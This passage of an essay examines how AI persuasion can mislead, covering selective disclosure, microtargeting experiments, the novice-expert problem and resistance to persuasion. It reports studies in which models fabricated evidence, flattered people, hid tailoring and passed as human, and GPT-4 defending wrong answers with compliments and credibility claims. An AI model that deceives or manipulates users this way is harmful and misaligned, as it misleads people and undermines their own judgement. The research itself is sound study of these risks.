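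Even people who know what they should be asking about tend to be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes laboratory games in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Players revealed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers weren't sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. On average, the players withholding information accurately guessed how receivers would react. The resident may get no feedback on the forecasts of a campaign's chatbot, since she might not find out for years whether they were right.

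Matters are worse if the listener doesn't know what the persuader wants, as with a general assistant that may or may not be neutral. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* (2006) models an expert who is either honest, and reveals every argument, or secretly biased. The expert can't lie, but the listener doesn't know how many arguments exist. In this model, a biased expert includes some unfavourable points to pass as honest, because an honest expert would rarely have arguments on one side only. A listener who understands this will mostly ignore those concessions and count the arguments for the expert's side. The more she expects the expert to be honest, the more a biased expert exaggerates.

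Dziuda also found that a listener may learn more from a less informed expert, because she can guess roughly how many arguments such an expert has come across, and so how many are missing. In terms of the table above, ten good findings from a neighbour who has read one article might come from a pool of 12, while the same ten from an AI that has read almost everything could come from a pool of 100. The AI's broad knowledge makes it worth consulting, but also makes it harder to tell how much it has left out. If the expert is probably honest, though, the better informed one is still the better choice.

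Warnings can give listeners some of the information they lack. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the researchers warned participants that language models may present information selectively and emphasise one side of an issue. In the second study, one version of the warning also said whether the AI had instructions to make the participant agree or disagree. This tells listeners the persuader's aim, which is one of the things they need to know in Milgrom and Roberts's analysis, but not which facts the AI has left out.

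Scepticism also blocks true claims. In the last row of the table, the listener ends at 50% whether the claim is true or false, so she isn't misled but also learns nothing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports a similar effect in an experiment where ChatGPT, instructed not to make up evidence, argued for the consensus of academic economists against common misconceptions. It persuaded people less when they thought it was politically biased.

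Even an honest advocate with the better case may not escape this suspicion by presenting all 100 findings. Experts in Dziuda's model can't credibly show that they have disclosed everything, and the resident can't check an AI's claim that it has left nothing out.

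## Fitting the argument to the listener's values and profile

An AI that can choose ten findings from a hundred can also choose the ten that will matter most to the person it is talking to. Campaigns do this with advertisements, using data about individuals or small groups, in a practice called microtargeting. An AI can make a new selection for each listener, based on at least four things.

The AI can answer the objections the resident states. If she says that the congestion charge will ruin the shops, it can cite New York's sales tax receipts and leave out the pollution figures. It can appeal to her moral values, telling someone who cares about fairness that drivers should pay for the delays they cause to bus passengers, and someone who cares about loyalty that the charge protects her neighbours' streets. It can use demographic data. If a voter file lists her as a 68-year-old homeowner,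 the AI might guess that she worries about getting to hospital appointments. Or it can infer her personality from how she writes, and describe lively pavement cafés if she seems outgoing or reliable journey times if she seems careful.

The AI learns the listener's objections from her messages. It has to guess anything else about her that she doesn't tell it, and a wrong guess can make an argument worse.

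### Experiments with personal data

The best-known evidence that personal data makes AI more persuasive comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Francesco Salvi and colleagues. They asked 900 people for their gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Each person then spent about ten minutes debating a topic such as school uniforms against GPT-4 or another participant, and some opponents could see those answers. When GPT-4 had the data, the odds that people would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than in debates between two people without data (95% confidence interval 26% to 161%). When GPT-4 didn't have the data, the odds were 22% higher, which could be chance. Human opponents did no better with the data than without it.

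The 81% figure is based on only 150 debates, and the gap between GPT-4 with and without the data was only just statistically significant. On topics that people tend to have strong opinions about, the advantage was no longer clear.

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, ran a much larger test with 8,587 Americans. Each person in the persuasion groups read one message of about 200 words by GPT-4 on one of four issues. Some messages were generic. GPT-4 fitted others to between one and nine true facts about the reader, such as party, religion and occupation, and fitted the rest to false facts. The effects, in percentage points, were:

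| Issue | Fitted to false facts | Fitted to true facts | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Sanctions on China | 4.2 | 7.3 | 11.9 |
| Support for NATO | 1.0 | 5.6 | 8.4 |
| Renewable energy | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Weighted average | 3.1 | 4.8 | 6.2 |

The difference between 4.8 and 6.2 could be due to chance, but there is no sign that true facts helped, and nine facts worked no better than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from 3,681 Americans, on immigration and on teachers' politics in the classroom. GPT-4's messages moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than the generic ones. In the 2025 study of 19 models, personal details added less than one point to the effect.

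Personality matching looks more promising in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024). Across four studies with 1,788 people, ChatGPT wrote advertisements and appeals from prompts as short as one line. Extraverts preferred an iPhone advertisement written for extraverts, and people who put more weight on fairness preferred a climate appeal about fairness. There was no such preference for appeals to care or purity. In a stricter study, where each person saw only one version, people still rated matched messages as more effective, but matching no longer clearly affected how much they would pay or donate.

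The 2026 results are just as mixed. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked Americans to divide a ten-cent bonus between themselves and several charities after reading short posts. In one study, charities received an average of 13.7% of the bonus each when their posts matched the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, compared with 11.1% when the posts were generic. In the other, matching did not increase donations. In both, people found posts that the AI had written for the wrong kind of reader less persuasive than generic ones.

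In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) had GPT-5.4 argue against expert advice about a fictional flood barrier. The model was less persuasive when it explained its arguments in terms of the listener's job, studies or hobbies. Adding a warm tone to the tailoring restored the lost persuasiveness but did not increase it further.

An assistant that remembers past conversations might have much better information about its user than a voter file does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version had summaries of the earlier chats, another had a profile based on a long questionnaire, and a third had neither. Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the AI or how many impossible suggestions they accepted. People whose AI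 had a memory did accept slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this exploratory result could easily be chance. The AI was also giving advice, not arguing for one side, and five days is short compared with the months of history an ordinary assistant can build up.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what the researchers measured. Matz and colleagues mostly asked how effective a message was, while Hackenburg and Margetts measured how far people agreed with a policy. People can find a message effective without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites experiments in which a chatbot's style changed people's trust and empathy but had no consistent effect on what they gave to charity.

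Researchers also disagree about which data matters. Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that demographic facts were never likely to help much and that psychological traits would do better. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, answered that demographic facts are what campaigns have. The GPT-4 in Salvi's debates had only demographic facts and apparently used them well, so the type of data can't be the whole explanation.

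Tailoring may also help more in short messages. In Salvi's debates, GPT-4 wrote only one or two sentences at each stage, and the charity posts had a limit of 280 characters. In so little space, it helps to know which point the reader cares about. A 200-word message has room for several points, and an AI that makes 37 claims will probably include one that matters to the listener, even if it knows nothing about them. This is only a guess, since none of these experiments varied the length, and the climate appeals that Matz and colleagues tested ran to several paragraphs.

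Simulated listeners are a poor guide to how personalised arguments affect real people. In *Ψ-Bench* (2026), where an AI model scores the conversations, persuaders did much better when they could see the client's full profile. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, however, describes an experiment in which results from simulated users suggested that personalised chatbots would make people behave in greener ways, but real participants showed no such change.

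On this evidence, a campaign would gain little by giving its chatbot the resident's voter file. Letting the chatbot respond to what she says may help more, since conversations persuade better than single messages, and this kind of fitting is also the easiest to defend.

### Reasoning from beliefs one doesn't share

Answering the resident's worry about shops seems more respectful than giving everyone the same speech, because it takes her doubt seriously. Appealing to her values is harder to judge, because the campaign may not share them. For example, atheist campaigners might tell a churchgoer that her duty to care for creation is a reason to support the charge.

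The political philosopher John Rawls thought that arguments fitted to the listener's values could be legitimate. He held that when citizens argue about fundamental political questions, they should be ready to offer reasons that people with other religions and philosophies could reasonably accept, an idea he called public reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this idea assumes people can reason well and still disagree deeply.

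Rawls (1997), in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, also allows what he calls reasoning from conjecture. The speaker argues from what he takes to be the other person's basic beliefs and tries to show her that they allow her to accept a reasonable political view, even if she thought otherwise. He must be sincere, must not manipulate her, and must explain openly what he is doing, including that he doesn't hold the premises himself. His aim is to clear up a misunderstanding, which may be partly his own.

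Schwartzman (2012), in *The Ethics of Reasoning from Conjecture*, uses conjecture to answer an objection to Rawls. If a churchgoer's faith conflicts with public reasons, Rawls's theory seems to offer her only the claim that public reasons should win, which won't convince her. Conjecture lets someone argue with her from within her own beliefs. Schwartzman defends it against the complaints that the speaker is insincere, imposes his own culture, and has no authority to say what someone else's beliefs imply.

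The complaint about authority changes when the speaker is an AI. A human outsider often knows too little about a faith to say what it requires, and a believer can correct the outsider's mistakes. An AI may be able to quote more of a believer's scripture than she can, so she may defer to a selective reading of it.

Rawls was concerned with the basic terms of political life, but his conditions are also a useful test for a much smaller matter like a traffic charge. The AI in Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment would fail it. To copy real campaigns and find the largest possible effect, they told GPT-4 to use the personal details without mentioning them, to avoid making the tailoring obvious, and to try to pass as human. An AI that met the conditions could tell the resident that the campaign cares mainly about air quality, but that the AI is appealing to her loyalty to her town because she said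 this mattered to her.

It should also say where it got a personal premise. Suppose she once asked her everyday assistant about inhalers for her daughter. If the assistant later brings up asthma in arguing for the charge, it should tell her that it is drawing on that conversation, since she mentioned the inhalers for a different purpose.

Telling people that a message is tailored to them may not make it much less persuasive. Matz and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the advertisements for particular personalities, and the matching effect was about the same. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, found a similar result with pop-up warnings on political advertisements. Campaigns therefore have little excuse for hiding their tailoring, but disclosure probably won't protect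 listeners. Disclosing the aim to persuade seems to matter more. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, a chatbot persuaded people less on all 60 issues when they could see that its aim was to persuade them and could read its exact instructions.

### Any premise that works

Rawls's speaker starts from the listener's beliefs and asks what they allow her to accept, whereas a persuader who only wants to win starts from the conclusion and looks for a belief of hers that leads to it. *MERIT* (2026) describes an AI agent for selling insurance that estimates at every turn of the conversation how close a customer is to committing, and records how well each strategy worked. A strategy can score well in such a record without giving the customer a good reason to buy.

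The difference shows when the listener's values count against the conclusion. Suppose the resident cares about her town, and also about the cleaners who drive home at 3 a.m. when there are no buses. Her concern for the cleaners is a reason to oppose the charge, or at least to want an exemption. A sincere speaker who had offered to reason from her values would have to address that concern, while an AI instructed to win would talk about the town instead.

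This is the same selection problem as with the ten findings, except that the AI is choosing among the resident's own beliefs, so the conclusion is more likely to feel like hers. But she can defend herself better here, because she knows what she cares about and can ask the AI which of her values count against the charge.

### Cases that can't all be true

Giving different people different arguments isn't wrong in itself. Rawls hoped that citizens would support the same basic principles from different starting points. A campaign can tell drivers about faster journeys and parents about cleaner air, and both claims can be true.

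Tailored arguments become a problem when they conflict. Suppose 100,000 cars enter the centre each day and the charge is $9. The AI tells a man who worries about the city's budget that the charge could raise $900,000 a day, which assumes that everyone keeps driving. It tells a woman who hates traffic that the charge could keep half the cars away. If it does, it will raise only $450,000 a day. The city can't get both the full revenue and the lighter traffic, but each listener may support the charge for one of them, and neither can see the conflict from a single conversation.

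Politicians have always told different audiences different things, but they can speak to only so many, and reporters hear some of what they say. A campaign could test its chatbot by checking whether all the arguments the chatbot makes could appear in one leaflet without contradicting each other.

### Arguments that nobody else sees

Jones and Bergen define rational persuasion partly as "publicly interrogable" argument. The resident can question the AI freely, but nobody else can question what it tells her. If a speaker at a public meeting misinterprets a religious teaching, other believers can correct him. In a private chat, only she can notice a mistake, and she may not know her scripture well enough. A public speaker also has a reason to avoid premises he couldn't defend to the rest of the audience.

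The publicity objection is stronger against the campaign as a whole than against any single chat. Doctors, priests and friends also give private advice fitted to one person, and nobody asks them to publish it, but they aren't usually pursuing one political goal through thousands of conversations. Human canvassers are a closer comparison, but even they can compare notes or take the script to a reporter.

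Alongside the chatbot's factual claims, the campaign could publish the values the AI may appeal to and the case it makes from each. Churchgoers could then read and dispute the case meant for them. Publishing the chats themselves would be a poor remedy, because the better the AI fits its argument to the resident, the more the transcript reveals about her, including her fears and her daughter's health. But an independent auditor could read a sample in confidence and look for cases that contradict each other.

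## Being convinced by an argument one cannot evaluate

An auditor might find contradictions in a campaign's chats, but the resident has to make up her mind without an auditor's help. If the AI tells her that a careful study compared shops inside a charging zone with similar shops outside it and found no loss of trade, she can understand the claim without knowing whether the comparison was a good one. She can only judge whether the AI is likely to know.

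The novice-expert problem is how to decide which expert to believe without sharing their expertise. Plato's Socrates wondered how anyone could tell a real doctor from a pretender, and the philosopher John Hardwig thought a layperson's trust in an expert was bound to be blind. Alvin Goldman was more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he listed five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, signs of interest or bias, and track records. He had human experts in mind, and all five work differently when the expert is an AI.

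### Judging the speaker instead of the argument

Goldman calls most of an expert's premises esoteric, meaning that the novice can't tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. She can still learn something from how the expert argues. If one expert has a rebuttal for every point and the other never answers any, the first probably knows more. Goldman thinks speed and smoothness are much weaker signs, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have them too.

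Fluency is evidence of competence only if speakers are less fluent when they are wrong, but an AI is quick and fluent about everything. The AI systems that beat the debaters took under a second to produce any reply. The resident also doesn't hear a rival try to rebut the AI. Some models display reasoning that she could seemingly inspect, but *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) argues that such displays encourage people to credit a model with human-like and even superior understanding, and so to defer to it.

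Agreement among experts is better evidence, but only if the experts could have disagreed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Suppose that an expert endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. A listener who starts at 50% should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, when that expert endorses a claim. A second expert then multiplies the odds by

P(second endorses it, if the first does and it is true) / P(second endorses it, if the first does and it is false).

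If the second expert is equally good and reached her view separately, the likelihood ratio is 4 again, and the listener's odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. The guru's followers would agree with him whether or not he was right, so for each of them both probabilities are 1, and the odds stay at 4 to 1 however many followers he has.

Copies of one AI model are much like the guru's followers. Asking the same model again may catch a random slip, but probably not an error that it learned in training. Models from different companies are less alike, but the companies train them on much of the same text. If a second model agrees 90% of the time when the first is right and 45% of the time when it is wrong, its agreement only doubles the odds that the first is right, from 4 to 1 to 8 to 1, or 89%. The resident could ask another AI about the campaign's claims, but she cannot find out how independent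 it is. Even her neighbours' agreement may be weak evidence if they all talked to the same chatbot.

Goldman treats credentials as agreement by other experts, since universities give degrees to people who have mastered what the field considers important. The nearest equivalents for an AI are test scores and reports by outside evaluators. These usually describe the model itself, whereas the resident is talking to a model with a campaign's instructions. In the 2025 study of 19 models, GPT-4o became much less accurate when it was instructed to pack in facts, and she could not have learned that from its test scores.

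Interests are often easier for a novice to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, mentions AI's freedom from social and economic pressure as one reason deferring to it can look attractive. An AI has no salary or career to protect, but its developers and operators have interests, and they can build them into its training and instructions, which the listener usually can't see. The resident knows whom the campaign's AI works for, but much less about whose interests shape the general assistant on her phone.

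Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whom to trust. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see. If someone keeps getting such predictions right, a novice can infer that they know something, even if she never learns how they do it.

AI ought to do well by this test, since users can see whether its code runs or its repair instructions work. But a track record applies only to a particular model doing a particular job. An assistant that is reliable with spreadsheets could still mislead the resident about traffic, especially if somebody has told it which side to argue for. To judge its record, she also has to find out when it was wrong.

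### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn from an AI's record. In each of four experiments, participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. In the first three experiments, people got about half right, about as many as they would by guessing.

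Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each. The researchers had instructed the adviser to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to make things up. Participants knew only that it might not always be correct. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people then switched to its answer.

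| Experiment | Told the right answers afterwards? | Adviser had always been right | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI adviser | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human adviser | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one the participant felt unsure about. People who learned the right answers along the way relied less on an adviser that had been wrong, but 61% still followed it after four wrong answers in a row. People who never learned the right answers followed all three kinds of adviser equally often. The adviser was right in about half of these last conversations, so following it wasn't always a mistake.

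In the third experiment, the adviser had to argue for a wrong answer on the last question, which each of the 420 students had already answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. With feedback, an adviser that had always been right talked 67% of people out of the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the always-right adviser succeeded 38% of the time and the always-wrong one 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

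The people in the 67% group used the track record as Goldman recommends, and it made them easier to mislead. Someone planning to tell one important lie would want to build up such a record first. So a good record protects a listener only as long as the adviser's aims stay the same, and people aren't good at guessing those aims. In the first experiment, participants who had talked to the always-wrong adviser knew that it was often wrong, but they rated honest error about as likely as instructions to mislead them (5.7 and 5.9 on a seven-point scale).

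People without feedback noticed some errors. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, the AI persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. But people who had resisted the AI that was always wrong trusted it no less on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the AI was unreliable.

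In the fourth experiment, some of the adults recruited online acted as advisers. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time. The AI was already ahead in the first conversation, where it won 83% of disagreements and the humans won 50%. People seem to trust an AI adviser from the start and lose that trust only when they learn it has been wrong.

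A perfect record helped the AI a great deal but barely helped the human advisers. The humans often didn't understand the answers they had to defend, so they may have explained even the right ones badly. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the humans', and 94% of the people it talked to guessed that it was an AI.

The AI was a little more persuasive when it was right. Across the four experiments, it won 81% of disagreements when it argued for the right answer and 71% when it argued for the wrong one. These figures cover only first and last conversations, where the adviser's record doesn't distort the comparison. The gap was about one percentage point among people who had been 50% confident in their own answer and 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. Being right therefore gave the AI little advantage when people were unsure, which is when they mostly ask for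 advice. Confidence was also a poor guide, as 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

In the fourth experiment, human advisers won 65% of disagreements when they argued for the truth and 33% when they argued for a falsehood, while the AI won 78% and 63%. The gap was 32 points for humans and 15 for the AI, though this difference could be due to chance. If it is real, then being persuaded by the AI was weaker evidence that a claim was true than being persuaded by a human, even though the AI persuaded people more often.

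These experiments tested more than argument. The AI made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which it argued for a wrong answer, and it did better when it flattered people. Most participants were psychology students, who earned nothing for being right and may have cared little about billiard balls. They might check more carefully if their health or money were at stake. But few people outside a laboratory ever learn immediately and reliably whether each piece of advice was right. Even if the resident eventually learns how the shops fared after the charge began, a recession or a new shopping centre could explain any change.

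### Ethics, where no feedback arrives

The resident also wants to know whether the charge is fair to the cleaners who drive home at 3 a.m. The city can measure traffic but not fairness. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, argues that some subjects are cognitive islands, where only an expert can recognise an expert. Most subjects aren't like this. A driver can tell whether a mechanic has fixed her car. She can't assess particle physics directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and she can see that their reactors work. Nguyen thinks ethics may be an island, because it seems to have neither a test that outsiders can use nor a link to another subject that has one.

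Some philosophers conclude that moral advice is useless, because the people who need it can't tell who is good at giving it. Nguyen thinks that goes too far. Someone with fairly reliable moral judgement can find a wise adviser and learn from them. But a member of the Ku Klux Klan, even one who is neither lazy nor dishonest, will probably choose an adviser who makes him worse and see the adviser's agreement as confirmation.

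A persuasive AI could do similar damage while sincerely trying to help. Some people who worry about AI risk imagine one that reaches mistaken ethical principles and argues for them so well that humanity adopts them permanently. The obvious way to train an AI in moral philosophy is to have professional philosophers grade its arguments. This makes that outcome more likely, because the AI learns to write arguments that philosophers find convincing, and these may not be correct.

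A developer could instead penalise the AI whenever it convinces its graders of something provably wrong. But this works only where someone can prove that the graders were wrong, which is rarely possible in ethics. The developer would have to hope that what the AI learned from checkable questions carried over to uncheckable ones.

*Dialogue*, a published conversation with the AI researcher davidad, is more optimistic. It suggests that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the leading models stopped merely mirroring human values and grasped what it means to be good. This would fit the older idea that a system superhuman at every kind of thinking would also be superhuman at morality. If so, a well-meaning AI is less likely to have badly mistaken principles. But anyone who decides that a model understands goodness relies on their own moral judgement, so the resident can't treat that verdict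 as an independent test.

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports studies in which British participants received AI advice on everyday moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, someone has promised to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds an online buyer who will pay $300. In one study, with 490 people, some participants first dealt with an AI that gave ridiculous advice. It told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share to try daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. People rated this AI as much less trustworthy than a sensible one, but its later advice about the dilemma influenced them just as much.

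The next study, with 663 people, varied the reasons the AI gave for breaking the promise. Sensible reasons worked no better than a bare recommendation followed by a neutral summary of the dilemma. Absurd reasons, such as the claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated, pushed people towards keeping the promise. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to each piece of advice as long as it looks good enough.

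The sensible reasons may have failed simply because they mostly told people that an extra $100 is useful, which they already knew. Explanations clearly did matter in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, where conversations with the AI changed 42% of people's answers, compared with 17% for a one-line hint. But this doesn't show whether people understood the explanations or only took them as a sign that the AI knew what it was talking about.

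### When deferring is reasonable

Deferring to an expert is often sensible. Some philosophers hold that if an authority is reliably better than you on a subject, its verdict should replace your own reasons, because mixing them in makes you less accurate. Lange argues that deferring to AI in this way would encourage people to stop noticing its mistakes, and that they should instead add its verdict to their own reasons.

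Suppose that an AI answers 90% of a certain kind of yes-or-no question correctly, the resident answers 60% correctly, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree, the probability that the AI is right is

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) ≈ 86%.

She should side with the AI, so both views give the same practical advice. But if the question is about her own street, and she is right about such things 95% of the time, the probability that the AI is right falls to 32%, and she does better by still weighing her own reasons.

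Lange therefore recommends that a listener defer strongly to an AI with a well-established advantage. The listener should hold back, however, if the question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI, if the AI has shown bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the listener has evidence that the AI probably hasn't considered.

The campaign's chatbot fails an earlier part of the test. Lange borrows a definition on which an authority must be prepared to help the listener reach her own goal, such as a true belief about the charge. The chatbot is an advocate, so it serves the campaign's goal instead. The resident can learn a lot from its facts, but she has no reason to defer to its conclusion, however well informed it is. A general assistant with a good record on factual questions has a better claim to her deference. She might reasonably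 accept its estimate of how much traffic will fall, as she would accept her doctor's advice about a drug. If she distrusted every strong argument, she would lose that knowledge too.

Someone who defers in this way has a reason for her belief, but it isn't the reason in the argument. Goldman describes a novice who doesn't share an expert's reasons for a conclusion but has her own reasons for thinking they are good. If the resident's reason for believing that shops will survive is that the AI seems to know economics, the study it cited has served more as a sign of its expertise than as evidence about the shops. By Mitchell and Douglas's definition, the AI hasn't persuaded her by argument.

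A listener's belief in an argument she can't evaluate can still be legitimate, but that depends on whether the AI deserves her trust. An AI that told her which steps she can't check, and how often it has been right about similar ones, would be more honest than one that gave her ten additional technical arguments.

The AI can't offer her a track record on whether the charge is fair, but she also depends less on one. She doesn't need training to see that a cleaner with no bus home has a complaint. If the AI points out that the poorest residents mostly take the bus, she can check that this is true and then decide for herself how much it matters. She has much less reason to accept the AI's overall verdict that the charge is fair if she can't follow its reasoning.

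## Whether people can resist, and what resistance costs

The resident can hear 37 claims in favour of the congestion charge, fail to answer any of them, and still keep her original opinion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on how society could cope with very rapid technological change, notes that people often hold on to their ethical and political opinions even when they can't answer the case against them. This may be sensible, though it looks obstinate, if the persuader could have made almost any conclusion sound right.

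### The case that people resist well

In 2010 the cognitive scientists Dan Sperber, Hugo Mercier and several colleagues proposed that people have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which check a message for reasons to doubt it while the listener is still working out what it means. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) lists the cues these mechanisms respond to. Listeners notice whether a speaker seems to know the subject, means well and has been right before. They also notice hesitation, overconfidence, and whether the message is consistent and fits what they already believe. Some of this vigilance is learned, such as suspicion of salespeople and advertisements.

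In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that most propaganda, advertising and missionary work has changed few minds. Some of the best evidence comes from elections. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman used 49 field experiments in American general elections to estimate how much campaign contact and advertising affect people's choice of candidate, and their best estimate was zero. People may be easier to persuade about a traffic charge, since few have a lifelong loyalty to one side.

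Experiments on AI give this view some support. In the 2026 chats, just over half of the people who initially opposed the stance the AI argued for still did not support it afterward. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this share was 66% to 76% when the persuader was human. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (2026) reports that people stayed anchored to their initial opinions even after repeated exposure to AI arguments.

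When people do change their minds, evidence seems to be the reason. The psychologist Tom Stafford, whom Moody quotes in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, calls this "good news for human reasonableness", because a persuader who needs evidence can go only as far as the evidence reasonably allows. *Just the Facts* (2026) supports his premise that persuasion depends on evidence. The study varied how an AI argued people out of conspiracy theories. When the AI was told to be as brief as it could while still being persuasive, its replies were about half as long and worked about as well. In one version that kept the facts, belief fell by 10.3 points. Without facts, the AI reduced belief by 7.2 points less than the standard version did (95% credible interval 2.8 to 11.4).

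The second half of Stafford's point is harder to accept. The AI in *Just the Facts* was arguing against conspiracy theories, so it had plenty of real evidence. In the experiments where an AI could invent evidence, it promoted such theories about as well as it debunked them. Listeners apparently notice whether a case contains evidence but are much worse at telling whether it is true.

Researchers also disagree about who resists best. Jones and colleagues found that people who scored high on a questionnaire about need for cognition, roughly how much someone enjoys thinking hard, resisted persuasion best. *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* found that people with a higher need for cognition were more easily persuaded, as were people who were agreeable, extraverted or trusting of AI. The findings may differ because the studies asked about different kinds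 of questions. Careful thought can expose a bad explanation of why a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth, but on a social issue it may mean taking more of the AI's case seriously. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable.

### Arguing back less

Vigilance depends partly on cues, such as fluency and patient help, that don't mean the same thing when they come from an AI. Patient help, for example, usually takes a person time and effort. Maynard calls an AI's fluency and helpfulness "honest non-signals" because they are real features of the system but not signs of knowledge or goodwill. An assistant also has no obvious motive to persuade, so nothing prompts the listener to treat the conversation as a sales pitch, whereas the campaign's chatbot tells her its aim at the start.

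However, people may relax even when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some believed they were talking to another participant, and others to an AI chatbot. A language model wrote all the replies and was instructed to persuade each participant of the opposite of their initial view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

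Tomaino traces the difference to a belief about AI. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a human, and many explained that it can't really hold an opinion or that its position is hard-coded, so they saw little point in arguing with it. The experiment isolates this belief well because both groups talked to the same model. But few people care about when others exercise, and they might defend a political view more stubbornly.

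The resident can't change the chatbot's position, because the campaign chose it. But she can still test its case by arguing back. If she objects that the cleaners have no bus home at 3 a.m., she finds out whether the campaign has an answer.

### Pushing back against an AI that pushes harder

Objecting to an AI's answer helps only if the reply reveals something. Researchers from MIT, Harvard, Warwick and elsewhere studied Boston Consulting Group consultants who used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. They logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants who tried to validate the model's answers (Walsh, *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*). Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, which presumably includes those who never challenged the model.

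When consultants questioned an answer, GPT-4 usually defended it with more statistics. If they kept pressing, it added apologies, compliments and assurances about its effort, but didn't change its conclusion. If they still objected, it used a wider range of tactics, including claims about its own credibility, more logical arguments and attempts to build rapport. It did this for wrong answers as well as right ones.

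The researchers call this "persuasion bombing", which makes some of it sound worse than it was. Many of the consultants had asked for a justification, and supporting figures are a natural reply. The study is also better evidence of how GPT-4 replied than of how often consultants gave in, and newer models may behave differently. Goldman thought that a novice could learn something from seeing which expert has an answer to every objection. A novice can't learn this way from an AI that has an answer whether it is right or wrong, and Walsh reports that the researchers advise checking facts outside the chat.

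### What an AI label does

Telling people that an AI wrote a message may not make them more vigilant. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed about 1,600 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy. They told some people that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels had no significant effect on how far people's views moved. In Tomaino's studies, being told that the other party was an AI made things worse.

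*The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (2025), a study of AI debaters, found instead that people who knew or suspected that an AI was involved were more critical of the arguments. A researcher quoted by Stanford (2025) concludes only that people "react differently to information when they think it comes from AI", which can be good or bad depending on the information. These results may be compatible, since someone judging a debate can mark an argument down without having to answer it.

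Labels that describe the persuader's purpose look more promising. The 2026 transparency study found that a chatbot persuaded people less when they could see that it aimed to persuade them, presumably because people have learned how to deal with advocates but not yet with AI. Practice with a truthful AI may not teach them much. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that such conversations lowered belief in false stories but built no lasting skill at telling them apart from true ones.

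### What a convincing argument is evidence of

Suppose the resident has become perfectly vigilant and wants to know how much weight to give an argument she finds convincing. Under Bayes' rule, the weight depends on how often she would have found the argument convincing if the claim had been false.

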